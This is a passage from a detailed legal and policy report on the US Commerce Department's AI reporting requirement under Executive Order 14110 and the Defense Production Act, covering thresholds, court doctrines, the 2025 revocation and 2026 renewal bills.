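| **Cluster speed** | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
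| **Cluster network** | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| **Cluster location** | A single data center | No such condition |

Excluding sparsity doubled the number of H100s an owner could hold before reporting, compared with the most inclusive way of counting. The faster network requirement also exempted some clusters, but dropping the single-data-center condition could bring in machines spread over neighboring buildings. The proposal still didn't specify a number format, so an owner would reach the threshold with about 50,500 chips using the 8-bit speed or about 101,000 using the 16-bit speed.

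A chip often multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step, and BIS specified that companies would have to count this as two operations. BIS defined training to include both the initial stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data, and later fine-tuning, but it did not say whether a developer should add together the operations from each stage. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage and 3 × 10²⁵ in the second would cross the threshold only if the two were added together. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, asked BIS to adopt the counting principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, had agreed on since the January survey.

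The proposed rule used a simpler trigger than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Any training run above 10²⁶ operations would count, so a developer couldn't avoid the first notification by arguing that its model was harmless. The rule would apply to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and individuals in the United States. Universities and nonprofits would also have to report. A foreign company that trained its models abroad generally would not.

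BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-funded technology companies. The range is surprisingly wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have wanted to avoid revealing what it had learned, or the survey may not have established how many companies exceeded the thresholds.

The estimated reporting burden was 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's work every quarter. That is little work for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s. The estimate might be too low for a developer with several models in training and many follow-up questions to answer, but even ten times as many hours would occupy fewer than two full-time employees per company.

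BIS planned to run the system under the Paperwork Reduction Act approval it already used for its industry surveys. It recognized that the answers would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store them. A file describing the weaknesses of every frontier model in the country would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

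### What happened to the answers

The public never learned which companies received the January survey, how many answered, what BIS asked them or which models they described. Commerce also did not publish an anonymized summary of the test results, although BIS often publishes such summaries of industry data. With so few companies involved, even an anonymized summary might have identified some of them. But without one, outside researchers could not judge whether the reports contained anything the developers had not already published about their models.

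BIS explained in the proposed rule how it expected the government to use such reports. Officials could see whether American companies were developing enough of these models for the defense industry, and whether the government should encourage more. They could judge which models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and decide whether the country needed to invest in defenses against dangerous capabilities that the tests had revealed. These are mostly decisions about what the government itself should buy, fund or protect.

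None of the official accounts from 2024 identifies a decision that changed because of a report. The closest is a statement by Thea Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export administration, who told senators at a July 2024 hearing that "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" under the Act inform the use of export controls. The hearing was published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). Kendler was describing BIS surveys in general and did not link any particular control to the AI survey. BIS did not attribute the changes to the thresholds in its September proposal to the pilot, though the pilot may well have shaped them.

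The reports could also have influenced what the government bought. The Congressional Research Service cites the analyst Michael T. Klare's argument that poor red-team results might deter large customers such as the Pentagon from buying a company's models. The information that the government compelled companies to report would then give it more leverage in contract negotiations. That leverage would depend on BIS sharing the results with the Pentagon and on the developer caring about losing the sale, so it would not work on a developer that had already refused federal contracts.

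The government relied on developers' consent to test models itself. Commerce reported in its anniversary statement that its US AI Safety Institute had begun testing major new models before release, under agreements with two leading developers. Section 4.2 did not require any developer to sign such an agreement.

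## Was the reporting requirement lawful?

Most executive orders tell federal officials what to do. Section 4.2 of this order also put duties on private companies, which a president can do only with power from the Constitution or an act of Congress. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, raised but didn't answer the question of whether the Defense Production Act gave President Biden that power. The order relied on the Act, so the reporting duty was lawful only if section 705 of the Act covered it.

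Most critics of the reporting requirement would never have had to file a report. In February 2024, 20 Republican state attorneys general, led by Utah's, sent a joint comment to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had asked for public comment on its tasks under other parts of the order, and the attorneys general also attacked the reporting requirement in their response.

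### Production and restriction

The attorneys general argued that the Act lets the President order and encourage production, but not supervise how a technology develops. They objected that the order gave the Commerce Department a "gatekeeping function", according to *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech* (Shaw, 2024). Witnesses repeated the argument at a March 2024 hearing, published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gave the fullest version, saying that the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no threat to supply, and that reporting wouldn't increase production.

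Bullock and colleagues, who defend the order's legality, reply that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding is. They find it hard to imagine a court ruling that a new technology's security flaws are irrelevant to a law meant to protect the security of the United States. A simpler answer is that section 4.2 didn't restrict anything. It gave the government no power to block a release, so a developer could file its report and release its model the same day.

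Chilson's point about supply would matter more for Title III subsidies, which generally require a finding that industry needs help. Section 705 has no such condition, and one reason to survey an industry is to find out whether a shortage is coming. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended its 2024 proposal on similar grounds in the Federal Register. It argued that manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, satellites and security software, and would need the most powerful models to keep up with foreign competitors. It added that the government couldn't rely on those models in dangerous work without knowing how their developers had tested them.

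This rationale explains some of the questions better than others. Whether a model might behave erratically inside a tank is plainly about defense supply, but whether it could help a terrorist grow a virus is mainly about public safety. BIS argued that the defense industry might have to build protections against such misuse, which is a less direct link to production. A court would probably accept that argument because the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security.

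### The lack of an emergency

Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, objected that the Act's powers were for war or national emergency and that "we are not at war today". Mace added that if AI was an emergency, it was a permanent one, so the new powers had no natural end. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, also called the reporting rule an abuse of emergency powers.

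Section 705 doesn't require an emergency, however, and the Act's other provisions don't suggest that Congress meant to imply such a requirement. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden's use of the Act was unlawful, but quotes a passage stating Congress's aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Mehra, writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, makes the narrower complaint that earlier presidents mostly used the Act for crises that had begun or were clearly foreseeable, whereas Biden used it for risks that might never materialize.

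But presidents have also used the Act to prevent harm. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) gives the example of blocking takeovers that would have given Chinese companies stakes in US chip makers. A president who blocks a takeover acts before the foreign owner has done anything wrong. This power shows that the Act isn't only for crises, but it isn't direct evidence of what section 705 permits, because Congress added it to Title VII in 1988.

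Critics can also point to President George H. W. Bush's 1992 signing statement, in which Bush warned that peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". Bullock and colleagues cite it as a sign that Biden's aggressive peacetime use of the Act was historically unusual and raised troubling questions about executive power. Bush's objection is a serious one about policy, but it arguably supports the view that the requirement was lawful, because he had little reason to object to peacetime surveys unless the Act allowed them. The Commerce Department published its assessment of the AI industry less than two years after Bush's statement.

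### The link to national defense

Section 705 covers only information that is "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act. Mehra argues that safety reports did not meet this standard because the Act is meant to secure goods and services for national defense, and AI was not in short supply. On this view, the government wanted the reports mainly to help it design future AI regulation.

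The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), a group that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, went further. Its paper *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* questioned whether even the most advanced models could help with biological weapons or hacking. As evidence, it cited a $5 million prize on offer for an AI that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their models had reached gold-medal level at that year's Olympiad, which weakened NTU's argument. The argument was weak even when NTU made it, because the government can reasonably survey an industry to find out whether a danger exists.

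Mehra supports the claim that the connection to national defense is remote by citing passages on ethical development, labels for AI-generated content, discrimination and lost jobs, all from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. The test results that section 4.2 required, on subjects like biological weapons and software exploits, have a much clearer connection to national defense. Bullock and colleagues add that a White House science council had already put "safe and/or secure AI" on its 2022 list of technologies potentially significant to national security.

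Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) as requiring a clear "nexus", or link, between an order and the purposes of the law behind it. In that case, a federal appeals court rejected President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, but it did so because the order conflicted with federal labor law. The nexus test comes from an earlier case, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), in which the same court let President Carter impose wage and price standards on contractors because the standards might plausibly save the government money.

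Under *Kahn*, a court would probably accept that the government needs to know about frontier models to prepare the defense industry. But in 2022 and 2023, several appeals courts read the purchasing law at issue in *Kahn* more strictly and refused to let President Biden use it to require vaccination for contractors' employees. Section 705 should help the government because it explicitly gives the President discretion over what information is necessary, but the information must still have some connection to the Act.

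The objection is much stronger against the last category in BIS's 2024 proposal, which would have let BIS ask for any other information about a model's safety and reliability. Suppose BIS asked a developer how often its chatbot gave biased advice about hiring. The answer might be useful to a civil rights agency, but BIS would have difficulty explaining why it needed that information to administer the Defense Production Act.

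### One survey or a permanent duty

Some of the order's defenders were uneasy about the duty to report "on an ongoing basis". Bullock and colleagues call it unusual because earlier surveys had been one-time. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that BIS's rule would require quarterly reports indefinitely. BIS could also have changed its questions each quarter, so a developer that accepted the rule wouldn't have known what it would have to disclose five years later.

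Bullock replies that nothing in the Act prevents a survey from being continuous. The government can also cite the section's references to reports and record-keeping. The 2003 amendment says the President's authority "includes" industry studies, which normally end, but lawyers generally read "includes" as introducing an example, not a limit.

A court would have expected BIS to explain why it was moving away from the one-time surveys of its 2015 rule. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency can adopt a new policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it. BIS proposed a separate regulation for ongoing AI reports and explained that officials needed up-to-date information to make decisions. It could also have argued that the AI industry changes too fast for occasional studies.

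The objection barely applied to the January 2024 survey, which was a one-time request to companies. It would have become serious only if BIS had finalized the quarterly rule. A judge might then have asked why no administration had found this power in section 705 for more than 70 years.

### Clear words from Congress

That question is central to the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that Congress must clearly authorize an agency to use powers of vast economic or political significance. The Court first used the name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal, and the Court held that Congress hadn't clearly given it that authority.

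A judge applying the doctrine first asks how significant the claimed power is, and often whether the agency has used it before. If the power is significant enough, general or ambiguous language in a statute won't support it. In 2023, the Court invoked the doctrine when it rejected the Biden administration's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student loans.

Mehra argues that the AI reporting duty might also qualify. Companies could face large compliance costs and delays in releasing products. AI was also politically significant. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, and 80 became law. At the House hearing, Chilson counted 28 AI bills in Congress and argued that the President couldn't use the Act to "skip ahead of Congress".

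But the costs were tiny compared with those in earlier cases. The software industry association SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) both thought BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all companies was too low, and the Chamber pointed out that reports would require work from engineers, testers, sales forecasters and lawyers. Even if the true figure were ten times as high and each hour cost $300, the annual cost would be $15 million, and the student loan plan would still have been more than 28,000 times as large. Companies also didn't need approval before releasing a model, so reporting didn't have to cause expensive delays.

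The political argument is better, but it risks treating a power over a technology as important just because the technology is. A questionnaire about banks doesn't raise a major question just because banks matter to the economy. Even if a court applied the major questions doctrine, section 705 expressly lets the President "obtain such information" and "require such reports". The government would have had to defend the subject of its questions, but not show that it had a power to ask questions at all.

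A licensing system would be very different from the reporting requirement. Requiring developers to get the Commerce Department's permission before training a model could have delayed products worth billions of dollars. Section 705 contains nothing about permits or bans, so the government would probably lose on an ordinary reading, before the judge considered the major questions doctrine. Bullock and colleagues accept that Congress would have to pass new legislation for a comprehensive licensing program.

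Congress doesn't give the President a power by failing to legislate, but defenders of the order sometimes relied on its inaction. Representative Gerald Connolly told Chilson that the President had to act on AI because the current Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them naming post offices. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act then contained a power to requisition property, but the government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions for using it.

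### The 2026 tariff decision

The Supreme Court returned to these questions on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power to "regulate" imports. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that this power doesn't include imposing tariffs.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it and rejected an exemption for emergency or foreign affairs laws. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the law was enough to decide the case. The dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, would have upheld the tariffs and wouldn't have applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs law of this kind.

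Mehra's 2025 paper called it "not inconceivable" that courts would apply the doctrine to executive orders. Three justices have now applied it to a decision by the President himself. Mehra also suggested that an AI order would be safer if the President presented it as a response to foreign threats, because judges often defer to presidents on foreign affairs. That protection now looks unreliable, since the same three justices refused to make an exception for foreign affairs.

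The tariff decision is only a modest problem for compulsory reporting. In that case, the government tried to derive a power to tax from the general word "regulate". Congress was far more explicit about information in section 705. The decision is a bigger obstacle to basing an AI licensing system on general phrases in an old emergency law.

### A survey without public comment

The attorneys general also complained that the reporting system was a "governmental black box" because the administration hadn't explained how it would use the information. Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024, about six months after the first survey, that the Commerce Department had still not issued any public notice or proposed rule about it.

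The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before it can bind anyone. Section 709 exempts regulations under the Defense Production Act from that law but imposes a similar duty. The public must get at least 30 days to comment, except on temporary rules in urgent circumstances. If the January survey was legally a regulation, BIS had skipped the required comment period.

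The BIS questionnaire probably wasn't a regulation. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which implies that some demands are neither regulations nor subpoenas. A questionnaire sent to particular companies fits "otherwise" fairly well. If BIS had told every developer above a threshold to keep reporting indefinitely, that would have been much closer to a regulation.

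A company might have done better by challenging the survey's paperwork approval. BIS planned to collect the quarterly reports under its existing Paperwork Reduction Act approval for industry surveys. It said in the Federal Register that most surveys under this approval cover standard business subjects, and that some add "a few non-standard questions". If the January survey used the same approval, a developer could have argued that questions about self-replicating software went well beyond it, and might then have escaped any penalty for not answering. But BIS could have fixed the problem by getting a new approval, so the developer would at most have delayed having to answer.

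BIS largely answered the complaint about public comment in September 2024, when it published its proposal and gave the public 30 days to respond. But it did not publish the detailed questions it intended to ask.

### Free speech

Several critics feared that the government would use test results to influence what chatbots say. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned the House subcommittee about "jawboning", in which officials informally pressure companies to suppress speech. The attorneys general suspected that the reports were a pretext for the government to "bend those AI models to the administration's liking". Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution replied that the critics were confusing surveillance with accountability for high-stakes uses of AI.

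The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, but the government can still require some reports, such as companies' tax returns and accident reports. Courts are more suspicious when a report forces a company to take a position on a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the owner of Twitter against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

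Most of what section 4.2 required developers to report, such as the location of a computing cluster or how they protected their model weights, didn't involve expressing an opinion. But BIS's proposal defined red-teaming to include tests for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and let BIS ask about safety in general. If BIS had asked how a model answers questions about elections or religion, the developer would have had a serious First Amendment case.

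Keeping the answers confidential might not have made such a question lawful. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names private, but the demand wasn't tailored closely enough to its needs. AI test results generally don't involve freedom of association, as donor lists do, but the decision would still give a court reason to ask why BIS needed politically sensitive answers.

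If officials used a report to threaten a company over its chatbot's opinions, the company could challenge the threat even if the original demand for information was lawful. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

### Searches and trade secrets

NTU claimed that the order violated developers' privacy and property rights, but didn't develop this into a constitutional argument. A Fourth Amendment claim about written reports would have to contend with *Morton Salt*, in which the Supreme Court rejected such a claim from a company required to file reports with the Federal Trade Commission.

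A developer would have a better case if prosecutors charged it with a crime before it had any chance to contest the demand. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the city couldn't punish hotels for refusing to show the police their guest records unless the hotels could first seek review from a neutral decision-maker. BIS could avoid this problem by issuing a subpoena and asking a court to enforce it, which would give the developer a hearing before it faced punishment.

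Companies were more worried about leaks. Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into Secretary Raimondo's email account the year before, and quoted a warning from the Brookings scholar John Villasenor that the data could become a "target list" for foreign adversaries. SIIA thought email was a poor way to send such reports. It explained that encrypting an attachment does little good if the sender emails the password separately and an intruder can read the whole inbox. It recommended an isolated system with strict access controls.

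Trade secrets are property under the Constitution, so the government sometimes has to pay for destroying their value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation if an agency disclosed a company's data after promising to keep it confidential. A demand for information is much less likely to count as a taking if the government keeps the information secret. The risk of a hack doesn't make the demand illegal, even though a hack would be disastrous for the developer.

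SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked BIS to protect the reports from requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to many federal records. Section 705 probably already protected them, because it bans disclosure and FOIA exempts records that another law requires an agency to withhold. BIS could have reassured companies by saying so in the final rule.

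### What BIS could have fixed

The open-ended questions and the lack of an end date were the most vulnerable parts of the 2024 proposal. BIS could have fixed the first by limiting its questions to subjects with a stated defense purpose. SIIA similarly asked that the requirement cover only records narrowly tailored to national defense. For each set of questions, BIS might have named the military or infrastructure program that needed the answers and the decisions they would inform.

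Mehra proposes that a lawful AI order should show a concrete connection to defense capabilities, focus on specific threats and serve tangible defense needs. Under those conditions, Mehra thinks courts would probably let President Trump require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities that foreign adversaries might exploit. Even this critic of Biden's order accepts that the government can sometimes compel a developer to report, so the disagreement is mainly about which facts it can demand and why.

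BIS could also have made the rule expire after two or three years unless it published new reasons to keep it. The system would then have looked more like a series of surveys, although a challenger could still have argued that it was in effect a permanent duty. Only Congress could have removed that doubt completely, by amending section 705 to authorize regular reports on AI models.

BIS wanted room to ask about dangers that nobody had thought of when it wrote the rule, and a narrower rule with a fixed list of questions might have missed them. BIS could have reduced that risk by adding subjects through short public notices, each explaining the subject's link to national defense.

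### Why no court decided

Nobody appears to have challenged the reporting duty in court before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Bullock and colleagues knew of no such lawsuit in July 2024, and three months later Bullock thought one was unlikely. Mehra still treated a court challenge as hypothetical in January 2025.

In the one related case, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued the Commerce Department and its standards institute in January 2024. The complaint, *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), asked only for records the foundation had requested the previous November about how the two agencies were carrying out the order. It didn't ask a judge to stop the reporting. Americans for Prosperity said the aim was transparency about the administration's authority and intentions.

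As Bullock points out, a challenge would probably have had to come from a developer that was subject to the requirements. A federal court normally hears challenges only from parties that a rule has harmed or soon will harm, not from a think tank or an attorney general that merely objects to the policy. BIS also never finished the quarterly rule, so a judge might have dismissed a challenge to it as premature.

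Anthropic and OpenAI did not dispute that BIS could require reports, and neither did SIIA or the Chamber. In its comment on the proposal, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and better security. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how the government used it.

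Leading developers had already promised the White House in 2023 to share some safety information, so the reporting requirement added little that was new in principle. A lawsuit would have drawn attention to whatever a company was refusing to disclose. The attorneys general also suspected that the rules would favor large, established companies over smaller rivals. If so, the companies best able to afford a lawsuit had the least reason to bring one.

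## What did the 2025 revocation end, and what power remains?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, ending a reporting requirement that had been in force for 448 days. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the AI order 59th among the 78 orders and memoranda it revokes, all from Biden's presidency.

Trump explained the revocations only as a group. In the order's opening section, he criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", and accused the previous administration of "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". He didn't mention AI there or argue that the reporting requirement went beyond the Defense Production Act. Republicans had been more specific in their 2024 platform, where they promised to repeal the AI order, saying it hindered innovation.

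Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Its full title begins "Removing Barriers to American Leadership", which reflects the main complaint about Biden's policy. Trump credited free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit for the country's lead in AI, and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

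### Instructions about work already done

Revoking an order doesn't automatically undo what agencies did under it. In the January 20 order, Trump therefore told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. He also gave them 45 days to suggest more Biden orders to revoke.

The January 23 order, which dealt specifically with AI, required an immediate review of policies that stemmed from Biden's order, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy, or propose doing so. That policy was to sustain America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic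 competitiveness and national security, according to AILA's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from an association of immigration lawyers that quotes the order.

An official could have defended the reports under that test because they covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are national security subjects, and placed little burden on developers. But few officials would have expected a president who had just revoked the reporting requirement to welcome that argument.

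Neither order took legal power away from the Commerce Department. The January 20 order includes a standard clause preserving "the authority granted by law" to departments and agencies, so Commerce could still demand information under section 705.

### The survey and the unfinished rule

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring AI developers to file quarterly reports, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS appears never to have finalized the rule or published a notice withdrawing it. A proposed rule isn't binding, so no developer has to file the reports.

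The law firm Steptoe, in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, described the proposal as based mainly on Biden's order and the Act. The revocation left the Act in place, so BIS could still have tried to finish the rule. But it would have had to rewrite much of its explanation, which presented the reports as a requirement of section 4.2 of the order.

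A proposed rule doesn't expire on a fixed date when an agency stops working on it. A future administration could in theory resume work on this one, but the public comments date from the autumn of 2024, and judges expect the public to have a fair chance to comment on the rule an agency adopts. BIS would be safer publishing a new version and requesting comments again.

The January 2024 survey was a single request with a 30-day deadline, so BIS had probably received most of the answers it would get by the time of the revocation. BIS doesn't seem to have announced whether it ever sent a second survey, and it has no obvious reason to send one under a president who considers the policy a barrier to innovation.

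The companies' answers probably remain in the government's files, since the January 20 order did not instruct BIS to return or destroy them. The ban on disclosing them and the penalties for refusing to answer both come from section 705, so they still apply. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a company that willfully ignored the survey could in theory face prosecution until early 2029. The Trump administration seems very unlikely to bring such a case.

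Biden's order also covered foreign customers of US cloud companies, using emergency powers from a different law. Trump reported the revocation to Congress in a March 2025 letter, published by the White House as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He noted that the national emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity remained in effect. The legal basis for regulating those customers therefore survived too.

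### An order and a statute

An executive order is a president's instruction about how to use existing powers. The next president can cancel it with a signature, without notice, a vote or a stated reason. Repealing a statute normally requires both houses of Congress to pass a new law and the president to sign it.

Section 705 is part of a statute, so Trump could not have repealed it on January 20. The 78 documents he revoked do not include Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that delegates the section 705 power to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can therefore still send a compulsory survey to an AI developer without a new order from the president, although a Secretary who did so against the president's wishes might be fired.

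If Congress had written the reporting requirement into law, Trump would have needed Congress to remove it. He could have told officials not to enforce it, but the companies would still have had a legal duty to report, and a later administration could have pursued those that hadn't.

Compulsion was less durable in this case than many contracts, although it is supposed to be the stronger alternative. Trump ended a duty that applied to the whole industry with one line in a list. If a developer had signed a five-year federal contract in 2023 that required it to share safety test results, that duty would not have ended automatically when a new president took office. An agency can usually cancel a contract early, but it has to decide to cancel that particular contract and may have to pay the company's costs.

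### How a later president could demand reports again

A president who wanted to require the reports again could use either a survey or a regulation. A survey is faster. The Commerce Department would follow its usual steps for industry surveys, and last time it sent one out 88 days after Biden's order.

The Paperwork Reduction Act could slow this down. If BIS's general approval for industry surveys didn't cover questions about AI safety tests, BIS would need a new approval, which usually requires a 60-day comment period and then a 30-day one. Officials can ask for emergency clearance if they can't wait. The law applies only to requests sent to ten or more people or companies. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers in the country, but the White House budget office presumes that a survey of all or most of an industry reaches ten.

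A developer would have a weak case against a single survey limited to security and dangerous capabilities. A paperwork mistake by BIS would at most delay the developer's answers.

A regulation would take longer and be easier to challenge, but it could impose a continuing duty. BIS would have to publish a draft, allow at least 30 days for comments and then issue a final version. Last time, BIS published its proposal 317 days after Biden's order and hadn't issued a final version when Trump took office 131 days later. If a president ordered a new rule on taking office in January 2029 and BIS moved at the same speed, the proposal would come out in early December.

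Developers could sue once the rule was final. They would probably repeat the existing objections to permanent reporting and open-ended questions, and also ask why the reports are now "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act when the government has managed without them since January 2025. BIS could answer that "appropriate" is a low standard and that models have become much more capable. It could also argue that not having asked for the information doesn't prove that nobody needed it.

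BIS would also need to rethink the thresholds. Developers have almost certainly trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations since 2024, so the old threshold would now cover more models, perhaps including some that no longer pose unusual risks.

President Trump could take any of these steps, because the power belongs to whoever is president. The only condition is that the Act is still in force, and Congress has recently been renewing it for months at a time.

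### An Act that keeps expiring

The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals of parts of the Act since 1950, or about one every 17 months. Some lasted five years and others only weeks. Congress has missed the deadline at least twice in the past 40 years. The first of those lapses ran from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War.

The Act's second lapse began in October 2025, during a government shutdown. On November 12, Trump signed a law that ended the shutdown and extended various expiring programs (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*, 2025). That law probably revived the Act, in which case the lapse lasted about six weeks. The Act's new expiry date was September 30, 2026.

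Congress next extended the Act in a stopgap funding law, which the Senate passed 90 to 6 in August and the House passed 370 to 48 on September 1, according to GovConWire. Trump signed it the next day. Section 2004, printed in the Congressional Record, amends the Act to move its expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026.

The Act's new expiration date is separate from the funding deadline, though both fall on December 11. An agency's stopgap funding ends early if Congress passes that agency's full-year budget, but the Act's powers last until December 11 regardless. Congress could also fund the whole government for another year and still let the Act expire by forgetting to extend it.

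### What stops in a lapse

Section 717 of the Act determines which provisions expire. Most of the compulsory powers do, while several provisions that protect or coordinate companies are permanent:

| Provision | During a lapse | What it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Title I:** priority orders and allocation | Stops | The government couldn't use the Act to make it accept a new order |
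| **Title III:** loans, purchases and subsidies | New deals stop, but existing contracts continue | It couldn't get new money under the Act |
| **Section 705:** information | Expires, though the government could claim two more years | It could contest a new survey in court |
| **Section 707:** protection from liability | Continues | Customers couldn't sue it for delays caused by obeying an earlier order |
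| **Section 708:** voluntary agreements | Continues | It could still coordinate with rivals under a government-approved plan |
| **Section 721:** foreign investment reviews | Continues | The President could still block a foreign takeover |

Timing could therefore matter a great deal in a dispute. If the Pentagon had threatened an AI developer with a Title I order in late October 2025, the company could have replied that the government didn't have that power. That would have been risky, because Congress revived the power a few weeks later.

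The effect of a lapse would be less clear for a company already working on a government order. The contract would continue, but the company could argue that it no longer had to put the government ahead of its other customers. Few companies would want to test that argument if they expected Congress to renew the Act within weeks.

### The renewal bill

The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on February 25, 2026, with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. It would renew the Act until September 30, 2031, which would give a president who took office in January 2029 more than two and a half years to use section 705.

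The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for the bill in April, which suggests that keeping the Act isn't very controversial, although members of both parties have objected to particular uses of it. Lawmakers rejected an amendment from Representative Sam Liccardo related to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

#### Information

The bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information under section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000. This may have no practical effect, because general federal sentencing law probably already allows fines at least that high. The maximum fine for an official who leaks a company's answers would also rise tenfold.

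The bill would also bar the President from using the section to obtain sensitive personal information. The Congressional Research Service describes this as information whose loss or unauthorized disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. That description would cover much of what users type into a chatbot.

BIS could still ask how often people try to get a model to help with a biological weapon, but it probably couldn't demand the conversations themselves unless the developer removed anything that identified the users. The rule would mostly not affect the test results that Biden's order required, since professional testers write their own prompts. It might cause more trouble if BIS asked which employees had access to model weights or what their background checks found.

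The bill's broader definition of national defense would make some questions easier to justify. It adds "public health emergency preparedness and response activities", and a model that could help someone design a virus is obviously relevant to those. BIS could then rely less on the argument that defense manufacturers need protection from misuse.

The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill doesn't mention any new power to require regular reports from AI developers. If the bill passed without one, lawyers could still disagree about whether section 705 allows a permanent reporting duty. The government might argue that Congress signaled approval by renewing the section after a very public argument about AI reporting, but judges generally don't give much weight to Congress renewing a law without addressing the dispute over it.

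#### Orders to companies

The bill's changes to Title I have attracted more attention because they appear to require an emergency. Under the bill, the President could use the powers only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a condition on the whole priorities power and concludes that it could restrict the President's discretion.

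The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) suggests that the emergency condition is narrower. The bill adds it to a subsection that limits when the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. That subsection would cover rationing AI chips among all buyers, but probably not an order for one developer to supply the Pentagon with a model. The President might therefore not need an emergency to issue such an order.

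Even where the condition applied, a president could satisfy it fairly easily. Presidents can declare national emergencies on their own, and some last for many years, such as the 2015 cyber emergency that Trump mentioned in his letter to Congress. The government might argue that an order concerning a model with hacking abilities addressed that emergency.

A smaller edit in the bill could matter more to a single developer. The President can use Title I when he considers it "necessary or appropriate" for the national defense, and the bill would delete "or appropriate". A developer could then argue that the Pentagon didn't need its model because a competitor was willing to sell a similar one. The President would still decide, and judges might be reluctant to second-guess him.

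The bill would also limit controls on civilian distribution to one year, extendable by 180 days, and raise the maximum fine for breaking Title I rules from $10,000 to $100,000. Agencies could waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies. That might reduce the paperwork for buying an AI model, but it wouldn't by itself change whether the developer had to sell.

#### A committee on emerging technology

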